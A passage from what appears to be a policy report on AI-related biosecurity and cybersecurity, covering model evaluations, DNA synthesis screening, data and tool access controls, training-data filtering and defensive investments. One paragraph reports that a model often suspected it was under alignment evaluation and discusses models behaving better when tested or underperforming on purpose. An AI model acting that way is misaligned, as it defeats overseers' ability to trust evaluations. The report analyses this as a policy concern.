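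OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This improves on testing a finished model for a few weeks, because evaluators can see how a company uses its models before release. But the comparison with bank examiners is generous, because examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while these evaluators are there because the companies agreed to it. Redactions also limit what everyone else learns, as they did with METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could demand a verifier's unredacted report, so companies could keep trade secrets from competitors without withholding information from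 the government.

### What a test can miss

Even a tester with full access may underestimate what a model can do. IFP notes that evaluators have to try different tools and set-ups to get a model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether the model really failed or the question was bad. O'Brien and colleagues warn that better software around an existing model may also bring out abilities that nobody saw at release, so a model that passed a test may need another one months later.

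Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might instead do badly on purpose. AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 hid any ability, but it does make a good result less reassuring.

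### Models that nobody submits

All these arrangements work best with a few large American companies. A Chinese developer has little reason to give the NSA 30 days with an unreleased model. CAISI can test an open-weight model once it is public, as it did with models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, but by then anyone else can download it too. For foreign models, the US depends on intelligence work and on inferring what they can do from what American models could do a few months earlier. This makes early reports from American developers more valuable, since the abilities they report may soon appear in models that nobody has to submit for testing.

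SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would miss most specialised biological models built at universities, because researchers can train them with far less than 10²⁶ operations and without a billion-dollar budget. Moran's bill, which would let Commerce set thresholds by capability instead of computing power, could reach some of them. But requiring every biology department to report within seven days would burden departments heavily and produce little information. A coordinator that academics trusted and could call about worrying results would probably learn more.

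## Which controls on laboratories, materials, data and models have been proposed?

Most proposed controls apply where someone doing harmful research would need something from another person or company, such as synthetic DNA, laboratory time, data or an AI model. Checks on DNA orders are the furthest along. In November 2026 the US government adopted a policy that will make them compulsory, but only for researchers with federal funding. Checks at cloud laboratories are largely voluntary, and restrictions on pathogen data and biological AI tools are mostly still proposals.

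CSET argues for measures at several points in the process, partly because pathogens can cause harm without any help from AI. With several checks, none of them also has to be perfect. If three independent checks each stopped half of all harmful projects, one in eight would get past all three. Real checks give less protection, since a group skilled enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next.

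### How synthesis screening works

When the detergent company orders DNA for fifty altered enzymes, the supplier can compare each order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It can also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. Software clears most orders. If an order matches the list, a staff member examines it and may ask the customer about the work.

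The customer check is important because sequence checks produce false alarms. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 1,000 false alarms to find the malicious order. They can clear many of these quickly if the customers are well-known vaccine laboratories. A newcomer working with an AI agent has no track record, so screening could become slower and more expensive if AI brings many more people into biology.

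The DNA synthesis industry began screening orders on its own initiative. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and that by the mid-2000s private developers had written screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House science office told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health agency ASPR. However, suppliers vouched for their own screening. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a June 2026 roadmap from IFP, reports that its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola virus's genome delivered to a shared office in 2025. Nobody asked them anything, although even an order for a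 fragment, which is not itself a virus, should have prompted questions.

### The new US policy

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes its requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers (machines that print DNA in the user's own laboratory), only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

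The main improvement is that suppliers will no longer assess their own screening. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and test both the screening software and the companies that use it. New benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

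Penalties this large may make universities overcautious, leading them to require extra forms for routine orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes reactions from several American biologists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found some key wording vague, and he expected the policy to greatly increase biosafety officers' workload. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and that funding is uncertain.

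The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after the executive order. The best open-weight models have recently been roughly two to eight months behind the best closed ones. A government that waited for a dangerous closed model before starting on a similar policy could therefore have it fully in effect about two years after open-weight models caught up.

The policy also leaves out anyone who doesn't take federal money. The detergent company pays for its own research, so it can buy from any supplier. Its supplier may screen all customers because it also sells to universities, but nothing requires that, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The executive order called for a strategy on privately funded research by November 2025, including a legislative proposal if agencies lacked the powers they needed. A year after that deadline,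 the new policy only encourages suppliers to apply the same checks to all orders.

### What Congress could add

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover the whole US market. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year of the bill becoming law.

| | November 2026 policy | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
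| Status | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Introduced January 2026, not passed |
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the US |
| Checks on suppliers | Verification and testing by NIST | Audits and tests at random intervals |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, and up to five years without new grants | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |
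| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |

The bill would also set up a way for suppliers to compare suspicious orders without revealing their customers' secrets, and a fast procedure for adding newly recognised dangers to the list. To help honest researchers, it would let suppliers offer quicker reviews to universities with good records, exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks, and have the government help suppliers with ambiguous cases.

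The DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA makers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because they have had to compete with companies that don't. For the same reason, legislators should be a little careful about taking their advice on the details. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the main risks. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more orders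 than a small one.

A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on August 31 and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. Even on that schedule, the rules would probably not bind every supplier before 2028.

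### Screening in other countries

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of certain sensitive products, including some synthetic DNA, to check their customers. New Zealand is also working on rules.

Hopkins thinks US rules could spread without a treaty, because a foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities would have to meet American standards. This would probably affect the large exporters first. A company that sells only in its own country would have no reason to change, so the British and European plans are important even if Congress passes a strong law.

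### How much screening can do

The leading campaigners for screening are fairly frank about its limits. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds this work. By 2030, it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants honest customers to get their DNA cheaply and easily, and policies and public disclosures to reveal little about which suppliers are less careful.

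A market that barely met the coverage target could still have nearly one in five suppliers not screening fully. Monrad and colleagues also acknowledge that advances in DNA assembly and AI agents mean today's screening is not enough by itself. They are supporting better software and tighter controls on benchtop machines, but as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing those machines. They say they would give screening lower priority if it became much less effective.

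Sequence lists only work if somebody has already recognised the danger. The Belfer Center report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for screening to consider what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. That would suit AI-designed DNA better, but function is hard to predict, and cautious predictions would delay more harmless orders. The US policy also doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Wang reports that it encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but doesn't require them to.

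In the same account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, because biologists can alter DNA without ordering it from a company. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

Even so, screening seems to be the best of the available controls. It works whether the plan came from an AI model, a textbook or a disgruntled expert, so adopting it doesn't require agreement on how much AI helps people cause harm. It also applies at a physical step that an AI agent cannot complete by reasoning alone.

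### Risky experiments and automated laboratories

Governments can also restrict the experiments themselves. Executive Order 14292 covers "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, with significant consequences for society. It suspended federal funding for such work in the US until officials wrote a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days but did not come out until summer 2026.

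SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules feared the new policy's vague wording would cause confusion. For example, research on whether a virus is likely to become resistant to a new drug may help protect the public, but whether the government will fund it may depend on how an official reads the definition. If the official takes six months to decide, the researcher may choose another subject. Rules that depend on funding also have little effect on private laboratories.

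A cloud laboratory is in some ways easier to supervise than an ordinary one, because every customer's experiment passes through the same company. Emerald Cloud Lab already vets its users and their experiments. A cloud laboratory that handled a pathogen covered by the Federal Select Agent Program would have to register like any other laboratory. But most of its checks on ordinary work are voluntary, and a careful company may lose customers to a less careful one.

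Experiments are also harder to screen than DNA. A supplier can compare a sequence with a list, but many steps in a dangerous project, such as growing cells or purifying a protein, look the same as steps in a harmless one. The reviewer therefore has to understand the purpose of the whole project. This is harder when a customer divides work among several laboratories for ordinary reasons such as price, or when an AI agent makes the booking. If an agent orders an unusual experiment, the laboratory needs the name of a person who can explain it.

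Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require all laboratories, including cloud laboratories, to meet biosafety standards that become stricter as the work becomes riskier. They also want federal rules for automated laboratories whose abilities, alone or combined with an advanced AI model, exceed a set threshold. Considering the laboratory and the model together makes sense because each may be fairly harmless alone. To offset the cost, they suggest tax credits, preference in government contracts and some legal protection for companies that submit to independent audits.

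Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on automated laboratories and on companies that do research for hire. Monrad and colleagues also want a reliable way to report signs of misuse to the police. A laboratory that turns away a worrying customer may tell nobody, so the next laboratory would not know about the refusal. Such a system would need rules about what counts as suspicious, or honest customers could be reported to the police because a reviewer misunderstood their work.

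### Tiers for pathogen data

Poor data limits what an AI model for biology can do, so some researchers want to restrict the most dangerous data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled loosely on laboratory safety levels. The levels would sort data by how much the data could add to a model's dangerous abilities, with stricter restrictions on more dangerous data. More than 100 researchers had already supported controls on biological data at a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference.

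A proposal described in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) would control only a narrow range of data, particularly datasets that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Biological models still lack enough of this data.

No country appears to have adopted such a system in law. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a federal office to oversee biological data, and want AI developers to disclose more about the biological data they train on. Medicine has a precedent for controlling access to data, since researchers must apply to use some collections of human genetic data. Those rules protect patients' privacy, and scientists have adapted to them.

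The strongest objection comes from COVID-19. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, examines how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists in China released the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days. A tiered system might have left the genome itself open. But researchers worldwide also needed to know quickly which mutations helped the virus spread or escape immunity, and the strictest levels would cover similar information. Officials would have to agree beforehand on a way to release data within hours in an emergency.

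In ordinary times, restrictions on biological data might hinder research less than they appear to, because the data are already hard to use. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, describes American data as scattered among institutions in incompatible formats. A shared, secure system could give approved researchers more usable data than they have now. It could also add another slow review process, particularly if its budget covered security but not the staff who organize the data.

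Data controls can't retrieve copies that people have already made, and one country's rules don't stop publication in another. The controls are most useful for data that nobody has collected yet, so they have to be in place before an automated laboratory can produce in a month the data that used to take years.

Scientific papers also need to be screened. Biologists often post preprints, papers that other scientists have not yet reviewed. The preprint server bioRxiv screens submissions for material that could pose a health or biosecurity risk. Its screeners have to decide quickly, often about specialist work, and they will probably receive many more papers as research is automated. A preprint is very difficult to withdraw once other people, or their AI agents, have downloaded it.

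### Access to design tools and general models

Developers could also use managed access for biological design tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) sorts tools into four levels of risk. The checks on a user depend on the tool's level and the kind of access the user wants. For example, a developer might let most people run a moderately risky tool through a website, but ask for proof of identity and a research purpose before allowing a download. Running a tool on the developer's computers also leaves a record of its use.

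These checks are voluntary, and they could easily favour people with well-known employers. A professor at a large university can prove her identity quickly, while an equally honest scientist at a small company, or at an institute in a country the developer knows little about, may wait weeks or get no answer. NTI rightly wants developers to balance security against fair access, but someone has to pay for staff to examine the difficult cases, and many biological tools come from university groups that have no such staff.

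Managed access also depends on nobody being able to build a substitute, and in SecureBio's tests GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt published tools from the papers describing them. A developer may have to leave some technical details out of a paper as well as restrict access to the software, which would make the work harder for other scientists to check.

Developers of general models face a similar choice about whether to remove some filters for users they have vetted. A vaccine researcher, for example, would be frustrated by a model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the same idea of trusted access in cybersecurity. This access helps legitimate users, but their accounts could be stolen, and a company under commercial pressure may become less strict about whom it trusts. Outside audits of who got access and how they used it would help with both problems.

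### Removing hazardous material from training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. Doing so reveals less if the model never learned the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with nearly seven billion parameters from scratch, using automated filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about biological hazards than unfiltered ones and did about as well on unrelated tests. The filtered models also resisted further training on as many as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biothreat-related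 text, performing more than ten times better than earlier safeguards added after training.

That result is encouraging, but the models were small by the standards of 2026. A larger model might infer some of the filtered material from the science left in its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. Filtering therefore gives less protection when an agent can search the internet, unless other safeguards also apply.

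Moonshot tried filtering out material on cyberattacks for a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer would want to remove. Biology may be easier to filter, since the most dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but nobody has shown this publicly with a model as capable as Kimi.

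The main weakness of filtering an open-weight model's training data is that the model can be retrained later. Anyone with the weights can train it on the material its developer left out, and the developer cannot stop them or even notice. Filtering still makes misuse harder, because retraining takes suitable data, computing power and some skill. It works best alongside controls on data, since retraining is much harder if only approved researchers can get the missing material. If that material is widely available online, filtering mainly delays an attacker.

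Filtering also disadvantages honest users. A small vaccine laboratory that can't afford a closed model, or doesn't want to send its results to another company, would get a free model with gaps in the subject most important to its work.

### Thresholds for stricter controls

Several groups would rather agree now on what should trigger these restrictions than impose them all at once. In the RAND report *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) propose an if-then framework that matches particular hazardous capabilities in biological AI tools to policy responses, including steps officials could take in advance. They argue that no existing mechanism connects safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules don't allow a near-real-time response to a new hazard.

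Suppose evaluators found that a free design tool let an ordinary laboratory do work that had previously required a specialist team, but only for harmless viruses. The response might be to test the tool more often and prepare a vetting system. If a later version did the same for viruses that infect people, the developer would limit it to vetted users. Scientists could see in advance which results would lead to restrictions, and wouldn't lose useful tools because of a danger that might never arise.

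A 2025 National Academies report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, recommended that the government track the collection of particular datasets, then look for the abilities that those data might produce. Because a capable model needs good data, this could give officials more warning than tests of finished tools.

Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported if-then thresholds and wanted specific, measurable indicators instead of broad scenarios. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, also calls for clear triggers and considers voluntary safeguards insufficient. But a threshold that works for five AI companies may not work for biological tools, which have hundreds of developers in dozens of countries. Thresholds also require someone to test the tools and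 someone with the authority to act on the results, and most university software lacks both.

### How strong are the objections?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 paper, gives reasons for caution about some of these proposals. It found that research on whether AI increases biological risk was immature and often speculative, and it warned against requiring companies to carry out assessments that lack rigour. It also noted that existing safeguards focus on laboratories, materials and synthesis, because turning a harmful idea into a live pathogen takes several physical steps.

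The evidence on how much AI adds to the risk has improved since 2024, although little of it comes from laboratories. A legislator unconvinced by it can still support synthesis screening, because DNA can be dangerous whether a person or an AI designed it. The case for restricting models depends much more on AI's contribution, so a weak test of that contribution could lead to a restriction that does little good.

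Supporters of open-weight models also argue that these models have practical benefits. The detergent company may prefer one because it can run the model without sending its recipes outside the company, and an academic can examine the model in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. If only a few companies may offer biological help, they will also decide which researchers get it. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power applies here as much as to general AI. Unlike a ban on releasing weights, filtering addresses some of this objection because the model stays open to everyone.

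Estimates of how much these controls would delay legitimate research are still mostly guesswork. The Senate bill would require a yearly report to Congress that includes the number of verified DNA suppliers, but not how many harmless orders they delayed or for how long. Adding those two figures would take little work and would show legislators whether the checks were becoming too burdensome for scientists.

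## What would limit the harm if prevention fails?

Early detection, protective equipment, medicines and prompt software repairs would limit the harm from an attack or accident. They would also help against flu and ordinary ransomware, which makes them easier to justify than most preparations for advanced AI. But many take years to build, and several of the most detailed proposals have lacked funding.

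### Why put defence first?

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, so keeping a dangerous ability inside a closed model delays its spread for a limited time. Air filters in hospitals, by contrast, work equally well whichever model an attacker used.

Developers also can't see what people do with a downloaded model. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, made public by Anthropic, of people who hid their location and asked Claude how to enhance pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location doesn't prove bad intent, but Anthropic could at least see the requests.

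Fist, Burga and Hwang complain in their IFP essay *Preparing for Launch* that AI safety researchers have paid too little attention to defences designed on the assumption that dangerous abilities will spread quickly. They still support some controls, including synthesis screening, because they expect biological defences to arrive slowly.

Everyday benefits strengthen the case for filtering indoor air. If the detergent company filters the air in its offices, it may lose fewer working days to colds each winter, even if nobody releases an engineered virus.

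### Does AI favour attackers in biology?

People who think so point to what each side lacks. A would-be attacker lacks knowledge, which an AI model can give to any number of people at little extra cost. Governments know roughly how to fight an epidemic but lack factories, stored equipment and well-ventilated buildings, which an AI model can't supply. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, conclude that AI helps attackers much faster than it helps defenders. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND also found in 2025 that biology favours the attacker, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of their work.

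The response to COVID-19 is good evidence that defenders are slow. By March 2020 the virus had reached nearly every country. The US government's Operation Warp Speed then helped produce a vaccine in nine months, which Fist and colleagues describe as more than ten times the normal speed. If cases of a new disease double every week, 100 cases become about 100,000 in ten weeks, long before a vaccine that takes nine months is ready.

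AI can speed up some defensive work, such as the early stages of drug development. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an early step in making a drug. Any resulting drug would still need trials and a factory to produce it.

The evidence about attackers is weaker. In the Active Site trial, AI did not significantly help novices with the central laboratory tasks. Attackers also lack physical resources, such as equipment and somewhere to work unnoticed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that terrorists and lone attackers had repeatedly attempted biological attacks with limited success, because the work is so complex. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that discussion of unconventional weapons has become "fantastical".

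Biology therefore probably favours a skilled attacker over an unprepared country, but that was true before chatbots. How much AI has added is still uncertain. The balance could change, as Amodei acknowledges in a passage quoted in *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*. Respirators and clean air work before anyone has identified the virus, so a country with plenty of both would be much harder to harm.

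### Does AI favour defenders in software?

A software company can use an AI model to find security flaws in its own code and fix them before release. It can then send the fixes to every customer at almost no cost, which no vaccine maker can do. If defenders search first and thoroughly, attackers should find fewer flaws.

So far AI has helped more with finding software flaws than with sorting and fixing them. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started a programme to help the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Many maintainers are volunteers, and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a "firehose" of findings that they must sort into real flaws and false alarms. In the first week, Trail of Bits engineers worked on 19 projects and found hundreds of real bugs. According to Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Patch the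 Planet to strengthen open-source software security*, 51 were notable security problems, and 19 of those had been fixed.

Users then have to install the repair. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) reports that US hospitals take an average of 491 days, or about 16 months, to apply critical security updates to their equipment. AISI estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a hospital scanner and the manufacturer issues a repair the same day. The average hospital would still be exposed for 9 to 12 months after an open-weight model could find the same flaw. The danger may start sooner, because attackers can study the published repair to locate the flaw.

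Defenders could still keep ahead of attackers in software, particularly where updates install automatically, as they do on most phones. Hospitals, factories and water companies are in a much weaker position. The Eclipse Foundation (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC expects a "vulnerability patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Organisations that already struggle to keep up with updates could fall further behind.

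### Watching for a virus that nobody has named

Most disease surveillance depends on knowing in advance what to look for, as Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection* explains. The usual laboratory test uses probes that attach only to the genetic material of a chosen pathogen, so it can easily miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software matches the fragments to known organisms, and specialists (or AI agents) investigate any it can't match.

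In 2025 IFP proposed that the US spend up to $100 million a year on a national system, which would take two to three years to build. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would get $80 million:

- $44 million to sequence nasal swabs from travellers at 20 US airports, with results in less than a day
- $10 million to sequence wastewater from aircraft at six airports
- $26 million to sequence patients' respiratory samples that had tested negative for known pathogens

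According to IFP's simulations, the swabs would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015 per cent of air travellers. If infections doubled every three days, the pathogen would take about 18 more days to reach 1 per cent. Hospitals could use that time to distribute equipment, and laboratories could use it to develop a specific test.

The CDC already collects thousands of suitable samples a week, but when IFP made its proposal, the agency's funding was restricted to tests for particular pathogens. The president's 2026 budget included a new "Biothreat Radar" system, which IFP wanted to centre on sequencing.

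The plan has some weaknesses. A virus released in Ohio might spread widely before it appeared among international travellers, although the patients' samples would partly cover that gap. Computers would also have to search billions of fragments a day, many of them from harmless, uncatalogued microbes. Officials who had responded to several false alarms might hesitate over a real one. But even a system that missed some outbreaks would be good value at this price, because it would also track ordinary flu.

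After running crisis exercises about advanced AI, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues also recommended better biological surveillance (*Infinite Potential*, 2026). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the law to specify how much of the country the surveillance system covers and how quickly it must detect a threat. They would pay for it through a "Biological Early Warning Trust Fund", which would provide money for several years at a time and release emergency funds automatically.

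### Respirators, medicines, factories and air

An early warning is much more useful if people can act on it. The first row of this table is based on IFP's costed proposal. The others are rough judgments, because the price depends on how many people a country wants to protect.

| Measure | Cost | Time to build | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning by sequencing | Up to $100 million a year | 2–3 years | Proposed |
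| Stored respirators and medicines | A large purchase, then storage and replacement | Months, if factories have spare capacity | Stockpiles exist, mainly for known threats |
| Standby manufacturing | Yearly payments to keep plants and staff ready | Years for a new plant | Reforms proposed |
| Advance purchases of broad antivirals | Mostly due only if a drug works | Years of research and trials | Few drugs work against many kinds of virus |
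| Cleaner indoor air | Equipment, electricity and maintenance for each building | Years to install widely | Filters on sale, newer lamps less established |

Respirators are the simplest of these measures. If reusable ones cost $25 each, a government could supply 20 million essential workers for $500 million. That would help keep hospitals, power stations and food deliveries running while scientists worked on a vaccine. Fist and colleagues suggest that signs of dangerous biological ability in an early version of an AI model could trigger a build-up of protective equipment. This would avoid buying too early, but only work if factories could deliver within the warning time. In early 2020, when every country wanted masks at once, many could not get enough.

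Medicines are harder to store in advance because nobody knows which virus they will have to treat. A broad antiviral would work against a family of viruses, but drug companies have little reason to develop one for a disease that doesn't yet exist. A government could give them a reason through an advance purchase, in which it promises to buy a set quantity if the drug passes its trials. If it promises $1 billion and the drug has a 25 per cent chance of success, the expected cost is $250 million. The promise might not attract a company that can't afford the trials, and a deliberately altered virus might resist the drug.

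Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for a "warm start", in which public institutions and companies are ready to respond before an emergency begins. They propose reforms to emergency manufacturing, drug development and clinical trials. A standby factory fits this approach, but it would probably have to make something useful in ordinary years. Otherwise, its equipment may not work when needed, and skilled staff would leave for busier jobs.

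Ventilation and filters remove some of the virus from indoor air. Fist and colleagues also want faster development of far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light intended to inactivate airborne viruses while people are in the room. Clean air helps people who refuse a vaccine or forget a mask, but millions of buildings would need the equipment. Their owners would pay for a benefit that partly goes to others. Charities have begun to support such work, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* sought projects on clean air and protective equipment.

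### Repairing the software that everyone shares

About 70 per cent of the code in commercial software comes from open-source projects, according to an assessment that IFP cites. A criminal who finds a flaw in this code can make millions from one attack, while the benefit of fixing it is spread among thousands of organisations, each hoping another will pay.

IFP's Operation Patchlight would spend $2.4 billion over three years. About $1.4 billion would pay for non-profit groups to use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source code. The other $1 billion would go to developers of AI tools for people who defend critical infrastructure. Many of these defenders work alone or in very small teams. For the only system administrator at a rural hospital, an AI assistant could identify the most important update, check whether it would disrupt other equipment and write the paperwork. IFP also wants AI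 companies to provide these defenders with at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap services for five years.

Companies have since started some of this work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders early access to a powerful model, and more than 30 open-source projects have joined Patch the Planet. In May 2026, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat promised $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for a similar effort, Project Lightwell, according to Linux Stans' *AI Found 3,900 Critical Open Source Bugs*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, produced open-source AI systems that find and fix bugs for far less than it costs to use Mythos.

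Governments therefore have less reason than in 2025 to fund the search for flaws and more reason to help hospitals and utilities install the repairs, because there are now more repairs to install and these organisations are not very profitable customers.

### The Great Refactor

Removing a whole class of flaws would be better than repairing them one at a time. Programs in the older languages C and C++ can read or overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory if a programmer makes a mistake. Such errors cause an estimated 70 per cent of the security flaws in those programs. A newer language, Rust, catches most of them before the program can run. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million.

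IFP estimates that this would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, and that repairing a flaw costs $3,000. Each flaw avoided would then save $27,000 on average:

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

The total therefore implies about 74,000 avoided flaws. Most of the saving depends on the uncertain 0.5 per cent figure. If attackers exploited only a tenth as many, the project would save about $400 million, still four times its cost.

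A translated program has to do exactly what the original did, and somebody has to persuade users to switch to it. IEEE Spectrum's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software* reported that AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with supervision, and that the project had yet to secure its $100 million. *CRISP & CLEAR*, from Galois, a company working on translation for DARPA, describes moving old C programs to Rust as far too expensive for almost all real uses. Coding models have improved quickly, so translation may soon be the easy part. IFP already considered human review the main bottleneck in 2025. It also acknowledges that many organisations would be slow to adopt the new versions, and that attackers would turn to other methods, such as tricking employees.

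### Which technologies should come first?

Differential technology development is the policy of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The order in which these technologies arrive can matter as much as how quickly they arrive. For example, if cheap pathogen detection arrives in 2028 and easy virus design in 2031, a country has three years to install detectors before the danger rises. If the order is reversed, the country faces three years of added danger before cheap detection is available.

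Fist and colleagues think governments can influence which advances come first, because AI improves fastest where data is plentiful and answers can be checked quickly. For example, paying for a large public collection of sequencing data could bring better detection software sooner. Sometimes waiting is better. Proving mathematically that all critical infrastructure software is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI might suddenly make it affordable. In such cases, they would prepare now for quick adoption, for instance by fixing slow government purchasing rules.

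They also think the original idea was too centered on risk and didn't account for the harm of delaying useful inventions. They cite an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year.

It isn't always clear which technologies are protective. Data on how viruses escape immunity could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. A policy of favoring protective technologies works best for those that are hard to misuse, such as air filters and safer programming languages.

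The Launch Sequence, which IFP published in 2025, is a collection of 16 proposals meant to turn this policy into projects, including the sequencing system, Operation Patchlight and the Great Refactor. IFP chose projects that companies were unlikely to pursue on their own and that someone could complete or fully set up by 2030. Some, such as a database to help researchers find new antibiotics, are more about science than security. IFP reports that many of the proposals have since gained practical support, and it has invited people to submit more.

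### Nine defences and six kinds of attacker

A RAND report from August 2026 examines which defences would stop which attackers. An October analysis of the report, ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), describes nine defences in four classes: limiting access to dangerous information, limiting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers. The researchers considered six kinds of attacker, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose capabilities in AI and biology nearly match America's.

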